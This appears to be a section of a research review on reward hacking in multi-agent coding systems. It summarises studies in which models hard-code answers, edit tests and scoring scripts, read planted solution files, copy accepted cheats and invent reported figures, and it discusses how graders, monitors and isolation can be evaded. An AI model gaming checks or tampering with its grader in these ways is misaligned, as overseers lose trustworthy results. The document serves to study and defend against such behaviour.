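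Instructions can also lead clean workers to cheat. Hu and colleagues used the cheating models as planners, and the Qwen-based planner told the coder to cheat in about 72% of its plans. When coders had one attempt, Claude Opus 5 cheated least, on 0.2% of problems, and Llama 3.3 70B cheated most, on 16%. When coders had up to 16 attempts and the planner revised its plan after each failure, Llama cheated on 41%. With an honest planner, no coder cheated on more than 1% of problems. The Qwen-based planner stated the trick openly in nearly all its cheating plans, but the Gemma-based planner disguised it in about a third of its own.

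An instruction can encourage cheating without describing a trick. Zhong and colleagues compared several prompts on impossible tasks. When the prompt told GPT-5 and o3 to implement the function and not modify the tests, both cheated more than 85% of the time, whether or not it also told them to pass all the tests. When the prompt told them to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. In the delivery-bug example, avoiding the words "make the failing test pass" may therefore not be enough. The orchestrator also needs to tell workers what to do if the test is wrong.

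Combining results is riskiest when no honest candidate passes. Hu and colleagues gave each of 14 models four programs, including one from a cheating coder, with a verdict on each, and asked for a final submission. When only the cheating program had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a cheat in 23% of cases where the trick was the configuration file and 43% where it was the early exit. For each trick, ten of the 14 models submitted a cheat less than 5% of the time. When an honest coder's program had also passed, no model submitted a cheat in more than 1% of cases.

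It is hard to say which agent is responsible for an accepted error. The orchestrator may have asked for a passing test, a worker may have hard-coded the date, and a reviewer may have approved the patch because it passed. If the wrong patch was the only one of 50 honest attempts to pass, and passed by luck, the cause is the number of attempts rather than any single worker.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests automated ways of tracing failures in logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are low largely because benchmarks allow only one explanation when several are plausible. Both studies concern failures that someone has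 already noticed. When a wrong answer is accepted, the log records a success, so people may not look for the cause of the error, and methods for dividing credit among agents would reward the agent that produced it.

### How one cheat spreads

Once a cheat passes, other workers may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents were released models with fixed parameters, so any change in their behaviour came from the text in their context, such as instructions, messages and a shared record of teammates' code.

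The tasks came from ImpossibleBench. One test checked for a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" with an explanation if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. The 33% rate therefore mostly reflects what the agents knew about the grader, and working in a team may have had little effect.

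When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. The figures for GPT-5.6-terra were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may be less resistant. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions after seeing five programs from the Qwen-based cheater, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

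Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision to accept a cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record (59 of 172) also cheated.

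Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that the word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. The second is that workers can learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct program fails, even when the cheat is labelled "rejected". This second explanation depends on the tasks being impossible, and workers would have less reason to copy a cheat in a shop where honest patches can pass.

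The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because agents in another experiment also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates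 fail. Cheating did not spread on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents pass code along a chain. Each agent reads k passing programs from the one before. Let θ be the chance that the agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it produces a passing program when it has seen none. If agents never cheat without an example, each step multiplies a small share of cheats by about

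R = k × θ ÷ u

Cheats spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five programs and a 4% chance of cheating, R is 0.25 when agents pass 80% of the time without cheating and 2 when they pass 10% of the time. Hard tasks make cheats more likely to spread too, because there are few honest solutions to dilute them.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 when the cheats included comments justifying them, and below 1 when they did not. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. When the researchers added correct programs, cheats persisted if the correct ones made up about 36% of the candidates and declined if they made up 53%, close to the predicted threshold.

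An orchestrator trained on verdicts could learn to pass accepted cheats from worker to worker, because the verifier would then accept more of their work. Neither study tested this. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

### Limits, fresh checks and shared records

The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of attempts. Results from Stroebl and colleagues support a low limit when errors do serious harm, but they come from single models writing short programs. The right limit for an orchestrator depends on how often its workers succeed honestly and how often the verifier accepts their mistakes. A pilot with audits can estimate both rates.

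A developer can also withhold verdicts until the final submission. Zhong and colleagues tested a stronger version by hiding the tests, which brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code for particular test inputs. A reasonable compromise would be to let workers run some tests and base the reward on others.

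Rerunning the same deterministic tests is useless as a final check, because they will give the same result. Suppose a second set of tests catches 90% of the errors that the first set accepts. After up to 100 attempts at the impossible task, a wrong patch gets through about 9% of the time if the orchestrator can submit only one patch to the second set. This rises to about 18% if it can keep trying after each rejection. The second set is therefore most useful when it gives one result and the run then ends. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not evaluate this.

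Hu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers. The reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew the code had passed the tests. The strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Every coder tested cheated less when asked to review its own code, though most still cheated sometimes. To stop a small share of cheats from growing in the chain with an R of 3.4, a reviewer would have to accept cheats less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing programs.

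Removing rejected cheats from shared records seems sensible, given that 34% of agents cheated after the AI reviewer's rejections, but Vaid lists this as a question for future research. The experiment with handover notes gives better support for starting each task with a fresh agent.

Vaid also tested a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. It worked much better when the cheat had no label. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. In a different experiment, a note from an honest agent in the record itself had almost no effect.

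Workers also need a way to stop without submitting. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag an impossible task for a person and end the attempt, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The option may not prevent cheating once workers have seen a cheat accepted, since 94% of Vaid's agents cheated even though they could also abort. Training may also make workers less likely to use it. If truthfully reporting that a task is impossible earns 0, the same as a failed patch, and an accepted wrong answer earns 1, the training update will discourage the report whenever another attempt in the group passes.

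## How reward hacking damages the verifier, and how to isolate it

So far, the shop's test suite has stayed the same while the orchestrator learned to get wrong patches past it. Reward hacking can also make the verifier itself less useful in four ways, some better documented than others.

| Damage | Example in the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors multiply until the verdict means little | The suite stays the same, but most patches that pass are wrong | Documented in single-agent training |
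| An agent alters the tests or the reward record | A worker deletes the 29 February test | Documented in single agents, inferred for trained orchestrators |
| A verifier that trains with the policy becomes lenient | A model that writes the shop's tests learns to write easy ones | Documented in a model that graded itself |
| Hacked results enter later tests, reference answers or training data | A new test expects the wrong date from an accepted patch | Partly documented; the full cycle is inferred |

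### Four kinds of damage

If the hacked share rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training, the chance that a passing patch is correct falls from one in two to one in ten. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured a similar decline in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a language model as the verifier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and GPT-4o-mini gave credit for each checklist item that an answer seemed to meet. At regular intervals, three stronger models judged the newly credited items. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, although GPT-4o-mini had not changed. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

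Some agents alter the evaluation code even when they haven't been trained on its scores. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had two open models work on machine-learning tasks in a folder that also held the scoring script. The instructions asked for a better score and didn't mention cheating, but the models edited the scoring code in half their runs. Both models did this at the same rate, and each ran under two agent designs, so one design may account for most of the edits.

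In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team found that a coding model tampered with tests in 3.7% of its attempts at training tasks and with the evaluation software in 8.3%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% for all attempts. Tampering may have failed because Qwen Team had already blocked the easiest methods, or the model may have tried it mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. If a worker's tampering succeeded, GRPO would reinforce the orchestrator's instructions that led to it, whatever the worker's motive.

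When a verifier shares its parameters with the policy, an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grading more lenient. The shop's test suite avoids this problem because it has no parameters to train. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers against a checklist. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the grades it gave itself rose. When a frozen copy of the original model did the grading, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps. A weak grader alone therefore explains why the policy didn't improve, but probably not why the self-graded model got so much worse.

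Dash and colleagues stabilised self-grading by also training the model on answers with known labels and penalising it for approving failed answers. After 100 steps, the best version scored 77.0%, a modest gain that required labels from outside the loop.

A model that writes tests can become lenient too. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model rewarded for both its code and its tests can write trivial tests that its own code passes. They instead trained two models, rewarding one for code that passes and the other for tests that expose faults. To prevent impossible tests, they ran each test on a known correct solution and replaced any wrong expected value with that solution's output. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rewarding tests because correct code passes them isn't enough, since correct code also passes a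 test that checks almost nothing. Joint training can also corrupt the answers. *V1* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy produces empty answers because the verifier can easily judge them.

Hacked results can also damage the verifier after the run that produced them has ended. Suppose the shop merges the patch with the 29-day February, and an engineer later writes a verifier test by copying the software's current output. For the order placed on 26 February 2023, the test expects 2 March, so the verifier now rejects any patch that gives the correct date, 3 March.

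Studies support parts of this cycle. Rajan found wrong patches among those that developers had selected as training data because they passed tests, and Zhang describes systems that fine-tune agents on records of their successful teamwork. Agents also change the tests that stay with a project. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading the same work. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because an agent had changed the test files to fit its code or added tests that didn't compile. No published study appears to have followed an accepted error through to a later reward.

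### Collusion between verifier and policy

Zhang calls the drift between a policy and a judge from the same model family "verifier collusion". The two models don't need to coordinate for this to happen. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If both misunderstand leap years, the judge approves the policy's incorrect 29-day February. Training then favours the mistakes they share, because the judge catches the others. Zhang notes that most existing remedies can reveal this drift but can't prevent it.

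A judge from another model family helps, but probably less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjusting for accuracy and other traits, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even across developers. These were exam questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to judging patches.

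Shared errors also limit the value of a second judge. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong patches. If their errors are independent, 1% of wrong patches get past both, but if the second judge accepts 60% of the wrong patches that the first accepts, 6% get past both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and using each vendor's more capable model didn't remove the correlation.

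In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy and the verifiers already came from different developers. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Overall, 36% came from crediting an answer that met only part of a requirement, 35% from assuming something the answer had not stated, and 29% from accepting a loose match. Where a judge is necessary, one from another model family is still worth using. For the delivery bug, comparing the patch's dates with those from an established calendar library would be a more independent check than adding a second language model.

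### Qwen Team's case for changing the verifier

Qwen Team, who studied four kinds of verifier, argue that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". They want a verifier to be cheap enough for training, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against a policy that learns to exploit it. They think most existing verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts cost too much to use at scale.

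The first was a test suite for repairing real software projects. An AI judge removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks. In a separate experiment, a monitor read the log of each attempt and reduced the reward if it found suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the official fix. An AI reviewer regularly searched new attempts for other tricks, and recurring ones were added to the monitor's list of suspicious behaviours. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the first two.

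| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scored better on the tests. The monitor both penalized the tricks and measured how often they occurred, so a model that had learned to hide them would also have scored well on the monitor's measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monitoring suppressed the listed behaviour, but weaker evidence that the remaining patches were correct.

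For web pages, the verifier was a language model with a checklist. When it graded only screenshots and source code, the policy learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. Qwen Team then had a program click through each page in a browser before the verifier graded the result. Training with this interactive verifier gave higher test scores and kept code length stable. In a separate test, fine-tuning on pages chosen by the verifier raised a model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

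For everyday programming, Qwen Team used feedback from engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled about 536,000 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies expressed disapproval and 3.5% expressed approval. A model trained to avoid the disapproved behaviour scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations.

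The verifier for entire projects written from a description was an agent that inspected the code and ran its own tests. Its task was to pick the best of up to four versions of each project, as measured by the project's original tests. It chose correctly 57.9% of the time with an early prompt and 67.4% with an improved one, but adding still more rules reduced this to 59.6%. Some early versions of the agent repaired the code before grading it, which hid the faults. Fine-tuning on 9,139 examples that the agent had approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples and 24.8 for all 19,050 examples without the agent's selection.

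These experiments show that policies exploit some fixed verifiers and that better verifiers help, but not that every fixed verifier must fail. The main comparison was between training with and without a monitor, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the monitor's list. Qwen Team also cite proofs by Skalse and colleagues to argue that hacking is inevitable, but training may never reach the worse policies the proofs describe.

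### The case for simple fixed checks

Training can't make a fixed check more lenient, and a person can read a simple one and work out what it will accept. In experiments by Dash and colleagues, a policy rewarded by fixed rules scored 88.9% on IFEval after 500 steps, compared with 85.0% for one rewarded by a 120-billion-parameter judge. The fixed rules had an advantage because IFEval uses the same kinds of rules. They also cost far less to run than the judge. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that organisations that already have access policies written as code can use them as a verifier at no extra cost.

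A fixed check can also be useful without being perfect. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the verifier's overall rate of accepting wrong answers constant and varied how many tasks shared an accepted wrong answer. Hacking increased as more tasks shared the answer. The effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model, so it depended on learning from one task carrying over to others. This supports repairing verifier errors that can be exploited on many tasks before repairing isolated ones.

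Changing the verifier during training makes the reward harder to interpret, because a rise may come from a better policy or a more lenient verifier. A reasonable compromise is to keep the verifier fixed during each stretch of training and change it only between stretches, after comparing the selection error of the old and new versions on the same graded results. This keeps the check open to inspection and still lets the developer respond to new hacks, as Qwen Team recommend.

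### Isolating the grader

Even a good verifier gives little protection if agents can alter it or its inputs. The six steps below keep the orchestrator and its workers away from the grader, the program that runs the verifier and records the reward.

| Step | Reason | Main cost | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the grader outside the agents' environment | Agents can't change the verdict or the reward record | A separate environment and a strict format for results | Misleading output from the submitted code |
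| 2. Give agents no write access to the tests | Agents can't delete or weaken a test | Someone else must repair faulty tests | Code written to fit the visible tests |
| 3. Rebuild the project from a clean copy before scoring | Altered tools and leftover processes stay behind | Computing time for every attempt | Harmful code in the submitted files |
| 4. Hold out some tests and their answers | Workers can't copy the expected values | More tests to write and less feedback for workers | Errors that no test covers, or answers available online |
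| 5. Log every change to the verifier | The developer can explain sudden changes in reward | Storage and time for review | A bad change that the reviewer approves |
| 6. Give workers only the permissions they need | One worker can't undo the other protections | Set-up work, and delays when a worker lacks access | Misuse of access that the task requires |

Running the tests in a separate environment isn't enough, because the submitted code runs there too and can produce a false report. The SplitBench system by Houlamy and colleagues addresses this by running the code in one environment and judging its output in another. For the delivery bug, a test environment would run the patched software on a set of orders and return the delivery dates. A grader elsewhere would compare them with the correct dates, which never enter the test environment. A false report that all tests passed would then have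 no effect. The grader must also limit the size and format of what it receives, since malformed output could crash it.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design. Many of the other 22 needed something the design doesn't support, such as a running service or a speed target. AI agents did the conversions at a median cost of about $10 per task, and the converted graders agreed with the original ones in 98.7% of comparisons. The converted graders also rejected all 429 attacks written to test them, while the original graders accepted 230. But a conversion was used only if it rejected these attacks, so this result isn't independent evidence that the converted graders resist attack.

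A separate experiment gives better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 307 attempts to get a passing verdict without solving the task, some with access to the grading code. It succeeded 64 times, but never through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Weak tests in the original benchmarks accounted for 47 of the successes, public answers for 12, imitations of the requested feature for three, and mistakes in the conversions for two. The instructions ruled out attacks on the containers and network controls, so the experiment didn't test those barriers. It also studied benchmarks rather than training, where a policy would have many more attempts to find a gap.

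Atinafu and Cohen tested two protections separately. Scoring with a clean external copy of the scoring code stopped tampering but left agents free to read the test data during training. Blocking access to that data stopped agents from reading it but did not stop tampering. Scripted attacks failed completely only when both protections were in place. Using the external scoring code added about 25–31% to the agents' median running time.

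For the clean rebuild, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) recommends copying only the expected output files into a new environment. This leaves less room for tampering than copying the whole workspace, as *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does. Among other precautions, *sudo L7* (2026) stops processes that the agent left running and checks that the grading program matches its official release. Rebuild time adds up in training. With 64 tasks per update, eight attempts per task and one minute per rebuild, each update needs about 8.5 machine-hours of rebuilding, although many rebuilds can run at once.

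Held-out tests offer less protection in training than in a single evaluation. The workers can't read the tests, but if the results determine the reward, the policy still learns which kinds of patches pass. Developers should therefore keep another set of tests that never affects the reward.

Verifiers often change during a project, as the repairs by Zarov and colleagues show. The developer should therefore log which version of the verifier produced each reward, along with the files it graded, to be able to rescore old results after a repair.

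Limiting permissions matters especially for an orchestrator because it decides what its workers can use. In the shop, the worker looking for the cause needs to read the source code, the one writing the patch needs to change it, and the reviewer needs only to read the patch and run tests. None of them needs the grader's credentials. The software that runs the agents should enforce these limits, because an orchestrator could learn to grant extra access if doing so increased its reward. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared credentials on a permitted service to leave notes for other runs. None of these studies tested permissions that an orchestrator passes to its workers, so the value of limiting them is inferred from ordinary security practice.

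An isolated grader can still depend on something the agent controls. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that passed because the submitted files had switched off a check that the verifier relied on. In another case, the agent found the hidden answers in a public source. Preventing the first problem requires restrictions on what submissions may contain, and preventing the second requires unpublished tasks or limits on network access.

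The largest remaining weakness is the specification, meaning what the task and its tests require. Houlamy and colleagues found that the tests for at least 34 of their 180 tasks accepted work that didn't solve the task. One task asked for a count of the tokens in a dataset, but the test checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so a file containing every number below ten million passed. The patch with the 29-day February would also pass the shop's tests, even with all six protections in place, unless a held-out test covered an ordinary year. The patch changes no test, needs no special access and still works after a clean rebuild, so the shop can catch it only with a better test or an audit.

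## Measuring reward hacking in a trained system

Suppose the shop's orchestrator passes the tests on 60% of bugs before training and 80% afterwards. The extra passes could be correct patches, incorrect patches that the tests accepted, or a mixture, and the training record doesn't show which. A pass is even weaker evidence of a correct solution when the agent is looking for a way around the test. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports an audit in which three models attacked 1,860 command-line tasks with instructions to find shortcuts, but without access to the verifiers' code. They passed 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classed 75% of those passes as hacks. The researchers checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

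Checks before training are meant to find gaps in the verifier. Measuring how often a trained system exploits such gaps requires information that the reward didn't contain, and there are four common ways to get it.

| Method | What counts as a hack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second, stricter verifier | A result that passes the training verifier but fails the second one | Misses errors that both verifiers accept |
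| A planted hack | Any use of a shortcut that the tester left in place | Misses every other hack |
| An impossible task | Any pass | Doesn't show what the agent does when honest work can succeed |
| Review by people or models | Whatever the reviewer judges to be cheating | Reviewers cost money and make mistakes |

### A second verifier that renames the objects

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built a second verifier for puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a logical rule that explains the labels. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car, car0, and goes east, while train1 has a blue car, car1, and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

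The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing the text with a model answer doesn't work well. The usual check applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. But a submission that just lists the correct labels also passes.

Isomorphic perturbation testing rechecks the submission on a copy of the puzzle with renamed objects. In the copy, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but the colours and other properties stay the same.

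| Submission | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car |
| train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because there is no train0 |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Passes | Fails, because there is no car0 |

A submission that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The last row is a list written as a rule, and GPT-5 gave an answer like this, naming one car after another. The method needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning outsiders can't read.

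However, renaming catches only answers tied to particular names. For the delivery bug, the closest equivalent is to repeat the test with a six-day delivery, which should arrive on 6 March. The patch with the hard-coded date fails, but the patch that gives February 29 days passes because it applies a general rule, even though the rule is wrong.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table shows results for the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score each model would have got from the label check alone.

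| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Score from the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

With only the label check, GPT-5 nano would have looked like the best model of all.

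Across all the models and levels there were about 500 shortcuts, over 90% of them in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the total, so the overall trend mostly reflects one small model. But GPT-5 mini followed the same pattern: 82 of its 83 high-effort shortcuts were in the harder half. With more computing effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real rules as well as more shortcuts. On the hardest puzzles, shortcuts made up 24% of its accepted answers at medium effort and 35% at high effort.

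None of the models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The evidence is not clear-cut, because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, and the researchers had to presume how the commercial models were trained. OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B allow a closer comparison. They had the same set-up, but OLMo-3.1 32B had longer RLVR training, and it took 13 shortcuts while OLMo-3 32B took none.

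The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded by the label check and the other by the check on renamed puzzles. Both copies were scored with both checks, with a maximum score of 10. For the copy rewarded by the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

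This comparison has only one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but it is fairly direct evidence that the weaker check caused the shortcuts and that the stricter one removed the incentive for them. Once the stricter check is used as the reward, though, a hack that still works after renaming would raise both scores and leave no gap between them.

### Planted answers and impossible tasks

A tester can plant a shortcut in an environment, along with software that records any use of it, and then doesn't have to judge whether an answer is honest. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this general method. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied it to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder called "admin" in the agent's workspace, containing the task's solution and tests, and logged every time the agent opened a file in it.

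Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning about hacks | Warning about a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
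| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a hack that nobody has found yet. That warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four models and failed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the solution and test scripts and then reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading them.

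Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first hacks came in the opening quarter of the run, which suggests that many agents found the folder while exploring rather than turning to it only after honest work had failed.

Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the software can detect only the hacks they planted. But the software records access to a file, which isn't always cheating. The folder's README explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The last two columns are therefore better evidence of rule-breaking than the first.

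Impossible tasks avoid this ambiguity, since a model can pass them only by violating the specification. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models (all except Gemini) on ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues' set of contradictory coding tasks, and each cheated on 78–100% of them. The same four cheated at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which uses ordinary programming problems but makes it easy to hard-code answers or edit the tests. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on the impossible tasks, so a model's hacking rate on one test doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

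### Shortcuts when honest work can succeed

An orchestrator usually works on tasks that its workers could solve honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on such tasks, in which agents cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and rebuilt damaged records. The tasks also allowed shortcuts based on common practices in evaluation software, such as keeping the grader's notes next to the task files. The benchmark used a program to check the results against hidden data and fixed rules to find signs of cheating in the logs.

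Success and cheating need to be measured separately because a result can be both correct and hacked. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found the grader's list of answers and copied it in two steps. Overall, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same success rate, 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in none.

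The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The gap was similar in all four kinds of task. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report that model's accuracy. It read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

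Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but not as a clean test of reinforcement learning, because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. OpenAI's reasoning models also cheated more than GPT-4o, which is consistent with the association. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training also included it, had the lowest rates of all.

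Every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The findings on planted files and train puzzles agree. When an honest solution exists, extra difficulty increases the effort it takes but not the effort the shortcut takes. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated less on harder tasks when the tasks were impossible, probably because honest work fails on those at any difficulty, and extra difficulty only makes the cheat harder to work out.

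Cheating also rose when Thaman linked tasks into chains, and it rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent couldn't check itself. This is a concern for orchestrators, whose runs are often much longer than the seven steps tested.

Reward hacking rates depend on the environment as well as the model. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs on average, and the success rate barely changed.

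### Reviewing the runs

Automatic rules need checking too. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had flagged and found three false alarms, then read 50 unflagged runs and found no missed cheating. That second result is weaker than it sounds. If a reviewer finds no hacks among n randomly chosen results, the true share could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at 95% confidence. For 50 runs this is 6%, so the rules could have missed nearly as much cheating as they found. By the same formula, a developer who wants to show that the hacked share is below 1% needs about 300 audited results with no hack among them.

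A language model can do much of the reading. Gabor and colleagues checked a model judge, held-out tests and a detector for edited test files against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. Held-out tests may still be worth having, because some cases, such as the 29-day February, are less clear than a hard-coded 5 March.

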